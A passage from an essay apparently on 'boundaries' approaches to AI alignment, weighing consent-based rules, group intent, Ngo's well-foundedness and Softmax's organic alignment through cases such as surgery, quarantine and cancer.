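*Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* distinguishes violations, which a boundary survives, from dissolutions, which destroy it and are more important to prevent. Violations include injecting someone with harmless saline, stealing from a house, and slipping across a closed border. The corresponding dissolutions are injecting a deadly poison, burning the house down, and overthrowing the government.

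This ranking usefully applies across levels, and it would justify restraining the saboteur if the election's failure would bring down the state. It does not decide the tumour case, where one side will be destroyed either way. It also implies that surgeons should operate on a patient who refuses, since surgery only violates a boundary that death would dissolve, and a rule meant to protect autonomy should not imply this.

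One possible rule is that an action may cross the boundaries of several protected systems only if each of them consents. If cells don't count as protected systems, the rule allows surgery on a patient who consents but not on one who refuses. The rule also handles some cases that involve groups. A government that invites an AI to read its citizens' private thoughts consents for the country, but the citizens whose thoughts would leak out have not consented. Similarly, an employee who offers an outsider the company's plans consents only for herself, not for the company. A commenter on *What is inside an agent's membrane?* makes the underlying point that a person may be inside several nested membranes, and that we need to know which one we are dealing with.

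The drawback is that everyone gets a veto, so a quarantine would be impermissible if even one infected person rejected it. Stopping an attacker by force would also be impermissible, unless attackers forfeit their claim. Fetuses and unconscious patients can't consent.

A group may also lack intent even when each of its members has it. In a toy model from a comment on Kulveit (2024), *Hierarchical Agency*, a set of agents has intent only if some combination of beliefs and goals would make their actual choice the single best one. Suppose two agents can each pick heads, pick tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Each can have intent separately, because flipping is the best choice for someone who expects an opponent to exploit any predictable choice. The pair can't, because its joint choice is an even mixture of four definite outcomes, and a mixture is never better than the best outcome in it.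 A rule that requires the pair's consent therefore can't be applied, since the pair has no goals on which to base consent.

Consent comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by respecting a boundary. It works best for competent adults who can say no, the cases the other approaches handle worst. It still needs a list of whose consent counts and a fallback for when someone's refusal will harm others. The fallback could be priority or severity. Any such combination depends on moral judgments about which systems matter and how much, and those judgments can't be derived from the probabilities, so Leventov is right to that extent. His objection is weaker against a plan that only forbids the AI to cross boundaries itself, because such a plan seldom has to rank boundaries.

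### Keeping conflicts from spreading between levels

Recent work on agents made of other agents concerns what a healthy relation between levels would be, and most of it does not use Markov blankets. Kulveit argues that the field lacks a good mathematical formalism for this. He wants one that treats parts and wholes as the same type of object and can describe conflicts between layers, including cases where a "superagent" gains agency at the expense of its "subagents". Ideally, it could also express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Infiltration meets the first requirement, since the same formula applies to a cell and a country, and its term for fellow parts measures one way a whole can encroach on a member. But it doesn't represent beliefs or goals, so it can't distinguish kindness from neglect.

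Richard Ngo, in *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds* (2025), proposes that conflicts should stay at the level where they start. He calls an agent well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its subagents do not cause conflicts within those subagents. He illustrates this with two imaginary countries. In the first, the east and the west come into conflict and may go to war, but each side stays intact, and they can later make peace or separate. In the second, the two factions live among each other, so every town and neighbourhood has its own power struggle and no treaty can end them all. Ngo suggests "peace treaties" in which the high-level parties agree not to exploit low-level divisions.

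He says he can't yet define the property precisely. Part of it can be stated in terms of boundaries. Rival groups may compete over what lies between them, but neither may infiltrate the other's members. An AI mediating between two states could adopt this as a working rule and refrain from manipulating either population, even for the sake of peace.

The rule has exceptions. A commenter on Ngo's post points out that the body ought to fight any of its cells that a virus has hijacked, and that employees should take sides when a manager is embezzling. In both cases the conflict is already inside the system, and only containing it would leave the damage unaddressed.

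The startup Softmax hopes to avoid such conflicts by giving parts and wholes a common aim. Softmax's *scaling alignment* describes "organic alignment", in which members of an interdependent group come to share the goal of helping the group flourish, as cells do in a body. It contrasts this with hierarchical control, which works until the people or rules at the top are wrong. Emmett Shear, who leads the company, compares the failure of organic alignment to cancer and the failure of hierarchical alignment to a coup, in a discussion quoted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*.

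Both failures start inside the whole, since a general who seizes the ministries is part of the country and a tumour is part of the body. By Critch's measure, the whole's infiltration can therefore be zero throughout both. Anyone who relies on boundaries to detect such failures in a group of AI agents would have to monitor the boundaries between members, because there may be no infiltration across the group's outer boundary.

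The biology of cancer suggests that we do not always have to choose between the cell and the body. In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) draw on a theory in which cells turn cancerous when they lose contact with the signals that keep them working on the body's large-scale structure, and fall back on the goals of single cells. They describe this using an agent's "cognitive light cone", the size of the largest goal it can pursue, rather than Markov blankets. On their account, misalignment between people and AI systems has the same form, and the cure is to enlarge what each party can care about.

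If the theory is right, a doctor might sometimes end the conflict by restoring the signals instead of killing the cell. Signals reach a cell through its receptors, which are part of its passive boundary, so this treatment would respect the boundaries of cell and body more fully than surgery does. Tighter control from above might worsen the conflict. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent* (2024) argues that cancer-like failures also occur in non-biological systems when the collective delegates too little control to its parts. Doctors would still need a rule about conflicts, because some cells no longer respond to any signal, and for those the doctor has to choose between cell and body.
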